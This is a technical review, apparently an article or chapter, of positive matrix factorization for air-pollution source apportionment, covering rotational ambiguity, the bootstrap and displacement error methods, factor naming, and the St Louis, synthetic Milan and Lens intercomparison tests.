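Analytical chemists have the same problem when they separate the overlapping spectra of a mixture, and they have often tried to calculate every possible solution instead of picking one. Lawton and Sylvestre developed the first method for doing this, for two components. The calculation with p and q above is a small case of it. Borgen and Kowalski solved the problem for three components. Gillis and Rajkó recall that chemists found the mathematics hard to follow, and that nobody developed it further for 20 years. Rajkó and István later restated it as geometry, using regions on a plane to show where each profile could be. Chemists first attempted four components in 2013. In 2022 Gillis and Rajkó wrote that working algorithms for the full regions handled at most four components, although one group had proposed a sampling method for more.

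Gemperline's 1999 method calculates less and does not depend on the special structure of chemical data. For each factor, it searches for the allowed rotations that make the factor account for the most and the least of the data. In the example, applying the same search to a single sample gives the limits of 29% and 100%.

Chemists also tend to start with better information. In chromatography, substances leave a column one after another, and each substance's signal is zero until its peak begins, so the chemist knows in advance where many of the zeros are. Zeros are less predictable in environmental data, and some ambiguity usually remains, according to Paatero and colleagues' 2014 paper on uncertainty. They expect the ambiguity to shrink as a data set grows, because a longer record often includes more days on which a given source contributes nothing.

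### Fpeak and contribution plots

Analysts traditionally explore rotations in PMF with a setting called Fpeak. A value of zero leaves the solution unchanged. A positive value pushes the program to subtract profiles from one another and add to the contributions, as in an elementary rotation with positive r, so the profiles become purer. A negative value does the reverse and blends the profiles. The analyst refits the model at several values and checks how the factors and Q change.

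Paatero and colleagues describe what happens as a solution is pushed to rotate. Q rises slowly while the solution still has room to rotate, then steeply once the factors have run into zeros and further pressure distorts them. Because real data contain noise, analysts also accept solutions that fit slightly worse than the best one, so the ambiguity is larger than the exact algebra implies. The 2002 paper's rule of thumb is that a rotation that creates k new values at or near zero is certainly allowable if Q rises by less than k. Analysts have treated increases of tens of percent as forbidden. Between these limits, the paper advises analysts to report the increase and let readers judge.

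Fpeak is a single number, so varying it traces a single path through a space that usually has many dimensions. In the example with samples of each source alone, suppose that Fpeak changes both profiles equally. The true profiles are already as blended as the data allow, so they can only become purer, ending at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Along this path, source 1's share of the second sample falls from 67% to 58%. The real range is 44% to 78%, about four times as wide. The share reaches 44% if only the first profile becomes purer, and 78% if only the second does. The range found by varying Fpeak is therefore only a lower limit on the ambiguity, as Paatero and colleagues stressed again in 2014. EPA's software now measures the ambiguity more directly by displacement, which moves one profile value at a time away from its optimum.

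No Fpeak value identifies the true solution, except in rare cases where the analyst already knows the pattern of zeros. A value that worked on earlier data may be wrong for the next data set. The 2002 paper warns that unusual pollution episodes, which may be the most critical ones, can have unfamiliar factors.

Gillis and Rajkó note that repeated runs from random starting points can reveal that a solution is not unique but generally cannot produce the whole set of solutions. Runs may also agree for reasons unrelated to the data. PMF2 keeps its factors positive by adding a penalty that grows as any value approaches zero. This steers the program towards the middle of the allowed range, but a true solution with many zeros is at the edge.

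Analysts can get further evidence by plotting one factor's contributions against another's, with one point per sample. Suppose the program has returned the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the five samples in the example, which include one sample of each source alone. The contributions are then the concentrations, and the points lie in a wedge between the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), with empty space beside both axes. In this solution every sample contains at least 25% of each factor, which would look suspicious to an analyst who expects each source to be absent on some days. Rotating the solution until the edges of the wedge lie along the axes gives the true profiles.

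Henry's program Unmix looks for samples that form such an edge and rotates the solution so that one factor's contribution is zero along it. Paatero and colleagues consider a factor found this way very likely to correspond to a real source, provided that the source was absent from enough samples. Otherwise the method can mislead, as with the three mixed samples, where it gives (7, 5) and (5, 7).

### Using knowledge from outside the data

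The remaining way to narrow the range is to give the program facts that are not in the measurements. Paatero and colleagues describe a study of Hong Kong air in which PMF put sulphate in almost every factor. The researchers found this implausible, so they refitted the model while pulling sulphate towards zero in several factors. Q did not rise significantly, and the factors looked more realistic. Analysts can also pull a factor's contributions towards zero on particular days. If a factory was on strike for a week, for example, the contributions from its factor should be near zero that week.

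An analyst can narrow the range of answers that fit, too, by fixing or limiting the known parts of a profile, as when PMF is combined with chemical mass balance. The program ME-2 also lets an analyst require the ratio of two species in a profile to stay within a stated tolerance of a known value.

In the example with three mixed samples, suppose the analyst knows that source 1 emits three times as much A as B. The possible range for source 1's share of the second sample then narrows from 29–100% to 50–78%. But if the analyst wrongly believes the ratio is nine to one, the range becomes 34–65%, which excludes the true share. The analyst can't detect this error from Q, because solutions with either ratio fit the data exactly.

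For this reason, the 2002 paper recommends that analysts report every constraint and the evidence behind it, so that readers can judge which conclusions still hold if a supposed fact is false. It also warns against using the same fact twice. An analyst who removes sulphate from the traffic factor can't then cite the low sulphate as evidence that the factor is realistic. As a compromise, the paper suggests using some of the outside knowledge to guide the fit and reserving the rest to check the result.

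Without such knowledge, an analyst can map the range of rotations, but according to the 2002 paper "there is no basis for choosing one of these rotations" as the best. Better software would not change this, because the measurements constrain only the product GF, which is the same for every allowed rotation. It may be sensible to prefer the solution whose profiles look most like known sources, but that preference comes from the scientist's knowledge of sources, not from the fit.

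### Estimating shares in place of factors

Recent work changes what the analyst tries to estimate. *Source apportionment of air pollution burden using geometric non-negative matrix factorization* (Jin, Salmerón and colleagues, 2025) studdoes Curtis Bay, a Baltimore neighbourhood beside an open-air coal terminal. Sensors at four sites measured black carbon, three gases and particles in four size ranges every minute. They did not measure chemical elements, so the data had no markers like lead. The data set had 451,946 complete records, or about 3.6 million values, roughly seven times what EPA's program can handle.

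The method, called GeomNMF, estimates an "attribution matrix" that gives the percentage of each pollutant due to each factor. In symbols, the share of pollutant j due to factor k is

φ_kj = ḡ_k f_kj / Σ_l ḡ_l f_lj,

where ḡ_k is the factor's average contribution. In the example, the three samples contain 16 micrograms of species A in total, of which source 1 supplied 12, so its share is 75%. The shares do not change if someone rescales a factor or measures one pollutant in different units. That is useful for sensors that report particles by mass and gases in parts per billion. The shares also stay meaningful if the sensors miss a source's main pollutant, whereas a profile that lists a source's percentage composition would be distorted.

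GeomNMF first scales each record so that its values sum to one. It then finds the outermost points of the resulting cloud and selects one per factor, so that the selected points enclose the largest volume. These points become the profiles, and the contributions and shares follow from them. In Curtis Bay, with three factors, the first accounted for 72% of the finest particles, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, and the second for 97% of carbon monoxide. The least certain result was the first factor's share of particles between 2.5 and 10 micrometres across, which was 70% with a standard error of 31 points.

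The Baltimore paper calls the shares provably unique, but the proof needs a much stronger assumption than fixed units. Given enough time, each source must come arbitrarily close to being the only one present. Jin and colleagues call this "probabilistic separability" in an earlier theoretical paper. It is more realistic than requiring perfectly pure samples, and it allows contributions to depend on the time of day or the weather. Without it, the shares are as ambiguous as the factors. In the example with three mixed samples, source 1's share of species A could be 58%, 75% or 100%, depending on the solution, and across all solutions it ranges from 29% to 100%.

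The theoretical paper checks the assumption on 2,025 days of particle measurements from the summit of the Greenland ice sheet, which it splits into six sources. Each source accounted for 89% to 98% of at least one sample, not counting the samples that GeomNMF had chosen as profiles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shares are calculated relative to the fitted profiles. Suppose the samples in the example densely filled the range of A-to-B ratios from 5:7 to 7:5, with none outside it. GeomNMF would take (7, 5) and (5, 7) as the profiles, many samples would appear nearly pure, and the check would succeed even though no source supplied more than two thirds of any sample.

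Both papers also compared GeomNMF with ordinary least-squares factorization, fitted with and without a small penalty on large values. In both places, the penalty changed the estimated shares by far more than their bootstrap errors. The Greenland paper concludes that the small errors reflected how stable the fitting program was, not how precise the estimates were. GeomNMF needs no such penalty, but it cannot use incomplete records, which meant discarding about 90% of the Curtis Bay data. Its theory also assumes that measurement errors multiply either a whole record or one pollutant's values across all records by the same factor. In simulations that departed moderately from this pattern, the error in the shares stayed stable but did not disappear as the data set grew.

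## Estimating the error: resampling, displacement and the two combined

An error interval covers only the errors that its method allows to vary, which is why the small bootstrap errors in the Greenland study were misleading. In their 2014 paper on uncertainty, which sets out the three methods now in EPA's software, Paatero and colleagues separate three causes of error in a PMF solution:

- Random error comes from the measurements. A laboratory that analyses the same filter twice gets two slightly different results.
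- Rotational ambiguity allows many solutions to fit equally well, or nearly so.
- Modelling error arises when the air doesn't behave as the equation assumes. A source's profile may change during the year, for example, or the analyst may choose the wrong number of factors or supply the wrong uncertainties.

More data reduce random error, because independent errors tend to average out. Hedberg and colleagues (2005) refitted PMF to random subsets of air samples from central Chile. For the species that identified the factors, the relative standard deviation averaged 7% when they used 85% of the samples and 25% when they used 33%. A longer record usually reduces rotational ambiguity too.

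Modelling error does not shrink as the data set grows. If traffic particles differ between summer and winter, ten years of data contain the same discrepancy ten times. Paatero and colleagues therefore expect modelling error to matter most, relative to the other two, in the largest data sets. More samples help only if the analyst uses them to support a better model, such as one with separate summer and winter profiles.

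### Refitting resampled data

The bootstrap (BS) estimates how much a solution would change with a different set of samples. EPA's software carries it out in five steps:

1. Divide the record into blocks of consecutive samples. For the daily samples from Sacramento, Brown and colleagues used blocks of three.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original. Some days appear several times and others not at all.
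3. Fit PMF to the new table with the same number of factors.
4. Match each new factor to one of the original, or "base", factors.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. For each profile value, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

Resampling uses blocks because one day's pollution tends to resemble the previous day's, so neighbouring samples are not independent. In *Assessing positive matrix factorization model fit*, Hemann, Brinkman and colleagues (2009) simulated a year of daily samples for Denver. Each day's total particle mass depended on the previous three days, and they chose four-day blocks.

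Matching is necessary because PMF returns the factors in no fixed order. The software compares the contributions of the new and base factors on the days in the resample, using the uncentered correlation

r = Σ_i u_i v_i / √(Σ_i u_i² × Σ_i v_i²),

where u and v are the two series of contributions. Ordinary correlation first subtracts each series' average, which makes it unreliable for a factor that hardly varies. Take the series (10, 10, 11) and (10, 11, 10). They are almost the same, and their uncentered correlation is 0.997, but their ordinary correlation is −0.5.

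The software assigns each new factor to the base factor with which it has the highest uncentered correlation, as long as that correlation exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8. Otherwise it labels the new factor "unmapped". The threshold is less strict than it looks, because contributions are almost never negative, so even unrelated series have a positive uncentered correlation. If each series has a standard deviation of half its average, that correlation is about 0.8.

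The bootstrap has the advantage of not depending on the general level of the uncertainties. If the analyst doubles all of them, the intervals stay the same, apart from any effect on how the software treats outliers. But the bootstrap explores rotational ambiguity only by chance. Days on which a source is absent limit how far the solution can rotate. If a resample leaves those days out, PMF may return a very different rotation. According to Paatero and colleagues, the resulting wide intervals are appropriate if the zero contributions on those days are unreliable or unlikely to recur, and too wide if they are reliable.

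### Displacing one value at a time

Displacement (DISP) keeps the original data and tests how far each profile value can move before the fit gets worse:

1. Start from the best solution, with its misfit Q_opt.
2. Fix one profile value, f_kj, at a new value d.
3. Refit all the other profile values and contributions, and calculate the increase dQ = Q(f_kj = d) − Q_opt.
4. Move d further up until dQ reaches a chosen maximum, dQmax. This gives the upper limit. Do the same downwards for the lower limit, stopping at zero if Q has still not risen enough.
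5. Repeat for the other profile values.

The software records the limits at four values of dQmax, typically 4, 8, 16 and 32. In ordinary regression with correct uncertainties, moving one estimate by two standard errors and refitting the rest raises the sum of squares by 4, so a dQmax of 4 would give roughly a 95% interval. Paatero and colleagues regard 4 as a minimum for PMF. Modelling error requires a larger dQmax, but the right value cannot be derived from statistical theory.

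DISP can find rotations because it refits everything else. In the earlier example with three mixed samples, source 1 supplies an average of 4 micrograms of species A per sample. If the analyst fixes this value at 5, the refit can attribute less of species A to source 2 and keep Q at zero. This works for any value from about 1.5 to 5.3, where source 1 supplies all of species A. DISP would therefore report that whole range as the interval, however precise the measurements were.

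Comparing the four dQmax settings helps show where the uncertainty comes from. If a solution has no room to rotate, Q rises with the square of the displacement, so quadrupling dQmax doubles the width of the interval. If rotation dominates, the interval hardly changes. In the five-factor solution for Sacramento, Brown and colleagues found that the nitrate intervals were almost the same at every setting, while those for sulphate, chlorine and silicon doubled when dQmax quadrupled. The uncertainty in nitrate therefore came mostly from rotation, while the uncertainty in the other three came mainly from the uncertainties assigned to the data.

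DISP's intervals are too short if those assigned uncertainties are too small, and too long if they are too large. EPA's software does not displace species that the analyst has marked as weak, because their uncertainties have been deliberately tripled. The limits also apply to only one value at a time. The upper limits for lead and silicon may come from different rotations, and there may be no solution in which both hold.

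Sometimes Q falls by tens or hundreds of units during a displacement. This means the supposed best solution was only a local minimum, and the analyst has to search for a better one before estimating any errors.

### Displacement within each resample

The combined method, BS-DISP, draws a resample, fits PMF to it, and then displaces selected profile values in the new solution. For each value, it records the lowest and highest result from each resample. The interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lowest results to the 95th percentile of the highest.

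In Paatero and colleagues' explanation, each resample gives a solution somewhere in the space of possible rotations, and displacement explores the area around it. Because resampling already moves the solution, the displacements can be smaller, with dQmax values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. This makes BS-DISP less sensitive than DISP to wrong uncertainties.

| | BS | DISP | BS-DISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Included | Included if the uncertainties are right | Included |
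| Rotational ambiguity | Partly included | Included | Included |
| Effect of wrong uncertainties | Usually small | Large | Moderate |

How well any of the three captures other kinds of modelling error is unknown.

The combined method, BS-DISP, takes a lot of computing. Paatero and colleagues estimate the work for a large data set with 30 species and ten factors, counting one ordinary PMF fit as one unit. The initial search takes about 20 units and a bootstrap with 50 resamples takes 50. Displacing all 300 profile values takes about 3,000, and doing so in each of the 50 resamples takes about 150,000. Analysts therefore displace only a few values in BS-DISP, usually those of the species that identify each factor. With one value per factor, the total falls to about 5,000 units. Sapper, Youn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Positive matrix factorization of large real-time atmospheric mass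 spectrometry datasets* that data sets have become so large that the traditional methods are impractical even for the factorization itself, without error estimates.

### Swapped and unmapped factors

All three methods produce warnings as well as intervals. The most serious warning is a "factor swap". During displacement, a solution may change gradually, with no significant rise in Q, until the coal factor has become the soil factor and the soil factor has become coal. The final solution describes the same sources as the original, with the labels exchanged. But every solution along the way also fits, including those in which both factors are half coal and half soil, so there is no good reason to report any one of them as the answer.

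The software detects swaps by correlating each factor in the new solution with each factor in the original. Normally, each factor correlates best with its original version. After a swap, two or more factors correlate weakly with their original versions, and the correlations between the exchanged factors are close to 1. If swaps occur in DISP even at the lowest dQmax, Brown and colleagues advise against using the solution. When only a few factors swap, the others may still provide useful information.

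An unmapped factor in the bootstrap is harder to interpret, because it may be an artefact of fitting too many factors or a real source that was active on only a few days. When the software draws a few hundred blocks with replacement, any particular block is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so a factor that depended on a single episode would disappear from those resamples even if the episode was real.

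### Coverage when the true sources are known

To find out whether the intervals contain the truth, Paatero and colleagues used the artificial data described earlier, made from four known sources and 16 species. Coal burning supplied 49% of the particles on average, soil 40%, copper smelting 9% and sea salt 2%. In the more realistic version, the standard deviation of the random errors ranged from 5% of the true value for sulphur to 125% for nickel. The researchers drew two sets of 50 samples and two of 261 from a longer simulated record. This table gives the coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true profile value, with realistic errors and the lowest dQmax:

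| Method | 50 samples, first set | 50 samples, second set | 261 samples, first set | 261 samples, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS | 78% | 81% | 75% | 59% |
| DISP | 95% | 100% | 92% | 89% |
| BS-DISP | 97% | 98% | 91% | 83% |

The bootstrap intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should contain the truth about 90% of the time if resampling captures all the error. Their coverage was well below 90% in every data set. It was no better, at 56% to 77%, when measurement errors were smaller (5% for every species). Each percentage is calculated from the 64 profile values of one simulated data set, so 95% and 97% differ by a single interval. The difference in coverage between BS and DISP is much larger and appeared in all eight data sets.

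These conditions favoured DISP because the researchers gave the program the exact size of the measurement errors and the right number of factors, which nobody can know for real air. They recommend repeating this kind of simulation for each new type of data because the relative merits of the methods may change.

Coverage was generally lower with more data, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the small data sets had too few days without a given source, so some intervals were long enough to contain almost any value. The interval lengths are consistent with this. Paatero and colleagues divided each interval's length by its midpoint, a ratio that reaches its maximum of 2 when the lower limit is zero. For BS-DISP, the median ratio was 2.00 in the first set of 50 samples and 0.85 in the first set of 261. With 50 samples, about half of the intervals therefore began at or very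 near zero. This is partly because the sea-salt factor contains almost none of most species, but the median was still 1.59 without that factor. Such an interval probably contains the true value, but it often can't show whether the source emits the species at all.

Intervals with high average coverage can also miss an important value. An analyst would use copper to identify the copper factor, and its true amount in that factor was 2.5 nanograms per cubic metre. In the set of 50 samples for which the paper gives individual results, all three intervals were too low: DISP gave 1.7 to 2.2, BS 1.5 to 2.1, and BS-DISP 1.2 to 2.3. With 261 samples, the DISP and BS-DISP intervals just reached 2.5, while the BS interval stopped at 2.4.

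### Detecting a factor that does not exist

Paatero and colleagues also fitted five factors to data from the four sources, the case in which a low Q made a faulty model look good. With 50 samples, the false factor reappeared in only 20% of the bootstrap resamples, while the four real ones reappeared in all of them. In DISP, the false factor swapped with others many times. The swaps disappeared when they refitted the data with four factors.

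The bootstrap was less clear with 261 samples, where the coal factor had split in two and both halves reappeared in 80% of the resamples. In the correctly fitted data with realistic errors and 50 samples, the real sea-salt factor reappeared in only 67%. That factor consisted almost entirely of chlorine and depended on a few days with high values. No minimum mapping rate applied to both data sets would have kept the real sea-salt factor and rejected the false coal factor.

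DISP distinguished the two cases better. The correctly fitted sea-salt factor did not swap, but the two coal factors swapped many times. Soil, copper and salt were unaffected. Q also fell by 28 during the displacements, compared with 0.2 or less in the correct fits. These warnings were clear, but the case contained only two deliberate modelling errors, the extra factor and the wrong uncertainties, and the paper cautions that the diagnostics may be less clear when several kinds of error occur together.

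### Sacramento, Milwaukee and Las Vegas

Brown and colleagues applied the three methods to three sets of real data: the Sacramento air samples, 53 samples of mixed sewage and stormwater from Milwaukee, and 1,405 measurements of organic particles taken beside a motorway in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas measurements are 20-minute averages from a mass spectrometer that breaks particles into fragments.

| Data and number of factors | Least reproducible factor in BS | Swaps in DISP | BS-DISP runs with swaps |
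|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento, 5 | Chlorine, 86% | None | None |
| Sacramento, 6 | Copper, about 90% | None | None |
| Sacramento, 7 | Sodium, 72% | None | 28% |
| Milwaukee, 3 | Metals, about 87% | None | 8% or fewer |
| Las Vegas, 3 | All 100% | None | None |
| Las Vegas, 4 | All 100% | None | 46% |
| Las Vegas, 5 | Night-time organic particles, 80% | None | 56% |

In Sacramento, adding a sixth factor separated copper and other metals from soil and smoke. Adding a seventh separated sodium from chlorine, but it improved the fit less and made the solution unstable. With seven factors, the bootstrap interval for copper in the copper factor ran from 0.12 to 6.5 nanograms per cubic metre, a fifty-fold range. Brown and colleagues concluded that the seven-factor solution probably should not be used.

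DISP gave no warning there or in any other real case, although it had easily detected the extra factor in the artificial data. One possible reason is that dQmax was too small. The six-factor Sacramento solution has a robust Q of about 40,600, roughly five times the expected value, which suggests that the uncertainties were too small or that the profiles changed over time. An increase of 4 is only 0.01% of that Q, while Paatero and colleagues give a rough range of 0.5% to 5% for a significant difference. DISP may therefore have explored only a small part of the range that an analyst would accept. Brown and colleagues recommend DISP as a first check but consider it invalid if Q differs from its expected value by a factor of ten or more.

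The Milwaukee table had only ten species, which is near the lower limit of what PMF can handle. The metals factor was probably less reproducible because its source was intermittent. Brown and colleagues accepted the solution anyway, partly because chemical mass balance, which starts from measured profiles, gave very similar results. That agreement is stronger evidence than a few hundred more resamples would have been, because the measured profiles came from outside the table.

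The four-factor solution for Las Vegas passed both of the simpler tests. Every factor reappeared in every resample, and DISP found no swaps, but factors swapped in 46% of the BS-DISP runs. This probably happened because leaving out certain measurements gave the solution more room to rotate, and the displacements then moved it far enough for factors to swap. The least certain factor, a partly oxidized kind of organic particle, accounted for 37% of the organic matter. Plots of one factor's contributions against another's also had slanting edges that the researchers could not straighten by rotating the solution. They took this as a sign of modelling error, such as profiles that changed during the campaign.

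They still preferred four factors to three. With three, the warnings disappeared, but so did the partly oxidized factor, and the DISP intervals widened. The remaining factors had probably absorbed some of the missing factor's material. Choosing the solution with the fewest warnings would have left out a large component.

For some data, no number of factors is satisfactory. Brown and colleagues describe an invented case in which four factors give a unique solution that fits badly, while five fit well but swap. If no other information helps to choose between the two solutions, they advise reporting both and how they differ.

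### Reproducible solutions that are not unique

The example with two sources shows the bootstrap's weakness. Suppose that a thousand precise samples range from 42% to 58% of species A, with many close to either end, and that the fitting program always chooses the tightest profiles that enclose them. Nearly every resample still includes samples close to both ends, so the program returns nearly the same profiles each time. It attributes close to 100% of the sample with the most A to source 1, with a very narrow bootstrap interval. The true share is 67%, and any share from 29% to 100% fits the data. Resampling shows that the program is consistent but doesn't make it try the other solutions.

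Factorizing a table of answers and their properties would carry the same risk. A "padding" factor could appear in every resample of the answers and still be only one of many that fit the table.

Hemann and colleagues found some narrow ranges of estimates that were wrong in their simulated year of data, which had nine sources and 39 chemical species. They fitted PMF to 1,000 resamples and recorded which days each one contained. This gave them a range of estimates for each source on each day, whereas the methods in EPA's software estimate errors only for the profiles and average contributions. A health researcher needs the error for a single day to compare traffic particles with that day's hospital admissions. The equivalent for a reward model would be the error in explaining the score of one answer.

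For four of the nine factors, the fitted contributions rose and fell with the true ones but were far too high or too low. Three more matched poorly in every respect. The paper concludes that estimates can vary little across resamples and still be badly biased. The bias may differ in size elsewhere, because several of the simulated sources rose and fell together and the researchers replaced readings below the detection limit with half that limit. Brown and colleagues count this replacement as a modelling error that none of the three methods can measure.

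A model with the wrong number of factors can also be more reproducible across resamples than the correct one. Hemann and colleagues matched factors between resamples by training neural networks to recognise each profile, since they considered correlations between contributions too sensitive to outliers. With nine factors, the correct number, they could not uniquely match 263 of the 1,000 solutions, compared with only 45 when they used eight. With eight factors, PMF merged meat cooking with natural gas burning, which made the factors easier to tell apart.

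Decisions about which resamples to keep also affect the reported error. Vlachou, Tobler and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a versatile source apportionment analysis based on positive matrix factorization*, analysed 150 filters from three places in Estonia and found seven factors. They replaced the fixed threshold of 0.8 with a statistical test. They kept a bootstrap solution only if each of its factors correlated significantly better with its own base factor than with any other, and vice versa. Of the 250 solutions, 62% passed.

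They then compared the factors with substances they had left out of the fit, such as levoglucosan, which burning wood releases. The solutions that passed generally agreed better with these markers than those that failed, which supports the selection. But the test also rejected some good solutions, especially for particles from plants and fungi, which were plentiful on only a few spring days. The published errors, such as the ±21% on wood smoke's 73% share of organic particles in Tartu in winter, come from the solutions that passed. They describe how much the estimate varies when all seven factors reappear, but not the uncertainty about whether the factors reappear. BS-DISP has a similar limitation, because it calculates its intervals without the resamples in which factors swapped.

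The choice of species matters as well. In *Toolbox for accurate estimation and validation of Positive Matrix Factorization solutions*, Dinh, Uzu and colleagues (2025) compared fits to air data from two French coastal sites, with either two markers of wood smoke, levoglucosan and mannosan, or levoglucosan alone. With levoglucosan alone, less of it was wrongly assigned to the traffic factor, and traffic was confused with other factors less often in the bootstrap. They suggest that including several markers that rise and fall together can add to the rotational ambiguity.

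In another test, they added two invented substances to data from Grenoble, each with its own pattern over time. PMF recovered each one as a separate factor, reproduced its values almost perfectly, and returned narrow DISP intervals. No source had emitted either substance, so a precise, stable factor is not proof of a physical source. The researchers had also set PMF to pull each substance into its own factor as far as possible, which probably narrowed the intervals. Dinh and colleagues note that published studies rarely report the bootstrap and displacement errors of solutions with such constraints.

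### When the interval undermines the name

An interval can be wide enough to put a factor's identity in doubt. Suppose an analyst labels a factor "diesel vehicles" because it contains a lot of elemental carbon, but the interval for elemental carbon reaches zero. Some of the acceptable solutions then have no elemental carbon in that factor, and so give no reason to call it diesel. Paatero and colleagues advise analysts in this position to report the uncertainty of "factor 1" instead of the uncertainty of diesel. They also recommend giving the upward and downward errors separately, because the intervals are often lopsided. If the intervals for the identifying species are narrow, analysts can reasonably treat them as errors in the source's profile, provided they identified the source correctly.

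## Naming the factors and testing them against known sources

To identify PMF's factors, analysts need evidence from outside the fit. They usually begin with marker species, such as levoglucosan for burning wood, or vanadium and nickel for heavy fuel oil. But few markers are unique to one source; soil and road dust, for example, both contain silicon, aluminium and magnesium.

Ratios between chemical species can help identify the source behind a factor. The *European guide on air pollution source apportionment with receptor models* (Belis, Favez and colleagues, 2019) includes a chart of two combustion products, each divided by elemental carbon, with separate areas for diesel exhaust, petrol exhaust and wood smoke. AQMx's *Source attribution*, guidance for air-quality managers, warns that such ratios are not absolute indicators, because ageing and transport can change them.

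### Profile libraries, wind, timing and inventories

A factor's whole profile is better evidence of its source than a single marker. Researchers have measured emissions from exhaust pipes and chimneys, and two public libraries, EPA's SPECIATE and JRC's SPECIEUROPE, collect the results. JRC's online tool, DeltaSA, compares an analyst's factor with more than a thousand library profiles.

The libraries cover some sources much better than others. In *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM10 source apportionment* (2019), Belis, Pernigotti and colleagues had 433 reference profiles for industry and 286 for traffic, but only 14 for ships. Some library profiles are factors from earlier apportionment studies rather than measurements at a source, so a match with one shows only that two analyses agree.

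The choice of similarity measure also affects which factors match a known source. Suppose two invented profiles both contain 70% sulphate and 25% ammonium, but the rest is 4% carbon and 1% vanadium in one, and 1% carbon and 4% vanadium in the other. Their correlation is 0.997, although the second has four times as much vanadium, the marker for heavy oil. *A New Methodology to Assess the Performance and Uncertainty of Source Apportionment* (Belis, Karagulian and colleagues, 2015) added the standardized identity distance, which gives minor species more weight. In most source categories, fewer factors passed this test than passed the correlation test.

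Wind direction can show where a source is. The European guide gives a formula for this, the conditional probability function:

CPF = m / n.

The conditional probability function (CPF) for a wind direction is m/n, where n is the number of samples taken while the wind blew from that direction and m is the number of those in which the factor's contribution was high. If "high" means the top quarter of all samples, and a zinc factor was high in 12 of the 20 samples taken in a north-east wind, the CPF is 0.6, compared with about 0.25 if direction made no difference. A zinc smelter to the north-east would then be a likely source.

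Timing gives further clues. Wood smoke should peak in the heating season, and traffic should fall at weekends. Daily filters can't show a rush hour, so analysts need measurements at least every hour to use the time of day as evidence. They also consult emission inventories, which estimate how much each activity emits in an area, to check whether a proposed source exists nearby.

### How naming goes wrong

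Ships and oil-fired power plants burn similar fuel under similar conditions, so their profiles are hard to tell apart. In the 2019 paper's example from Lens, a town in northern France, many groups analysed the same measurements, and nine of the 38 sets of results included a factor named "ship". These factors contributed an average of 3.8 micrograms per cubic metre, or 15% of the particles. But Lens is 75 to 80 km from the nearest harbour, and even in seaports ships contribute at most about 10% of primary particles (those emitted directly as particles). The factors probably contained a lot of material from other sources, and the town's location was better evidence of this than the chemistry.

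A single factor can also contain two sources. In a table in the European guide comparing three methods, PMF had one factor for regional and marine particles, at 23% of the total, while chemical mass balance listed them separately, at 18% and 3%. The methods agreed fairly well on vehicles, at 10% to 13%, but their estimates for clay were 16%, 31% and 41%. Combining similar categories did not resolve the disagreement, as mining and industry together came to 32% with PMF and to 47% and 48% with the other two methods.

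The opposite error is to split one source into several factors. In the 2015 tests, a program called COPREM returned 13 factors for data made from eight sources. The extra factors came partly from dividing ammonium sulphate into two closely related compounds, and partly from an attempt to find secondary organic particles, which the data did not contain.

Profiles can also change on the way to the station. Sunlight and reactive gases break down some organic markers, including levoglucosan, so less of the marker may reach the station from a distant wood fire than from a local one. Other particles form only in the air. Ammonium nitrate, for instance, forms from ammonia, largely from farms, and nitrogen oxides from engines and other combustion. Most PMF studies report "ammonium nitrate" or "secondary inorganic aerosol" as a source, but these labels describe a substance without identifying the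 farms and engines that emitted its ingredients.

### St Louis and a synthetic Milan

The 2015 tests measured how well different groups could do all of this with the same data. Over two rounds, the groups submitted 47 solutions with 344 estimates of average source contributions.

In the first round, 16 organisations analysed about 180 real samples of fine particles from St Louis, covering 44 chemical species. The organisers supplied measurement uncertainties, detection limits and an emission inventory, but did not reveal the location. Nobody knew the sources' true contributions, so the organisers compared each estimate with a robust average of the participants' results. An error that most participants shared would not show up in this comparison. Some participants reported ship emissions here as well, although St Louis is far from the sea and has only river traffic.

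In the second round, 21 organisations analysed 364 artificial samples with 38 species. The organisers had built the data from eight sources, modelled on Milan, and added random noise of 20%. They again hid the location but supplied 23 local source profiles. This time they knew the right answer:

| Source | True average (micrograms per cubic metre) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 12.69 | 29% |
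| Ammonium sulphate | 7.12 | 17% |
| Traffic exhaust | 6.63 | 15% |
| Industry | 5.11 | 12% |
| Wood and other biomass burning | 4.33 | 10% |
| Soil dust | 4.01 | 9% |
| Road dust | 2.68 | 6% |
| Sea salt and road salt | 0.52 | 1% |

More than half of the solutions had eight factors, and all but one had between six and nine. The St Louis solutions varied more. Half had six to ten factors, and six solutions had more than ten. Over both rounds, tests of the chemical profiles confirmed 83% of the names participants chose.

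Salt was the hardest source to estimate in the synthetic data. Most solutions overestimated it, and more than half of the estimates fell in the worst scoring category. Belis and colleagues suggest that 1% of the total mass is roughly the smallest contribution these methods can quantify. One solution, from a method that allows negative contributions, assigned salt a negative amount. Such methods can compensate for too much mass in one source by assigning a negative amount to a minor one. Half of that method's scores were unsatisfactory, far more than for PMF.

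The time series for road dust matched the truth less well than any other source's, probably because solutions did not separate it properly from soil dust. Many solutions slightly underestimated nitrate and sulphate, the two largest sources, but not by enough to receive a poor score.

The synthetic data were easier to analyze than real air measurements because the uncertainties were consistent and the models' main assumptions, including stable source profiles, largely held. Good results in this round show that analysts can separate sources when those assumptions hold.

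### What a 50% target allows

The overall result was that 87% of the 344 estimates met the quality target, with 85% in the first round and 89% in the second. The test used a z-score, a measure that organisers of laboratory comparisons use to check whether a laboratory's result is close enough to a reference value:

z = (x − X) / (0.5 X).

Here x is the participant's estimate of a source's average contribution and X is the reference value. The factor 0.5 is the 50% target, which the organisers took from the European Union's quality objective for models of annual particle concentrations. Wood smoke's true contribution was 4.33, so an estimate of 6.5 has a z-score of 1.

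The 50% is the unit in which the test measures errors, not the largest error it accepts. The Lens exercise, which used the same methodology, accepted z-scores from −1.96 to 3.99. With those limits, an estimate passes if it is between 2% and 300% of the reference value. For wood smoke in the synthetic data, that would mean any value from 0.09 to 13 micrograms.

The limits came from more than 200 scores in a test with known contributions. The organisers removed outliers, fitted a curve to the remaining scores, and set the limits to include 99% of the curve. A passing score therefore shows that an estimate is no worse than analysts usually produce, but not that it is accurate enough to justify closing a road or a factory.

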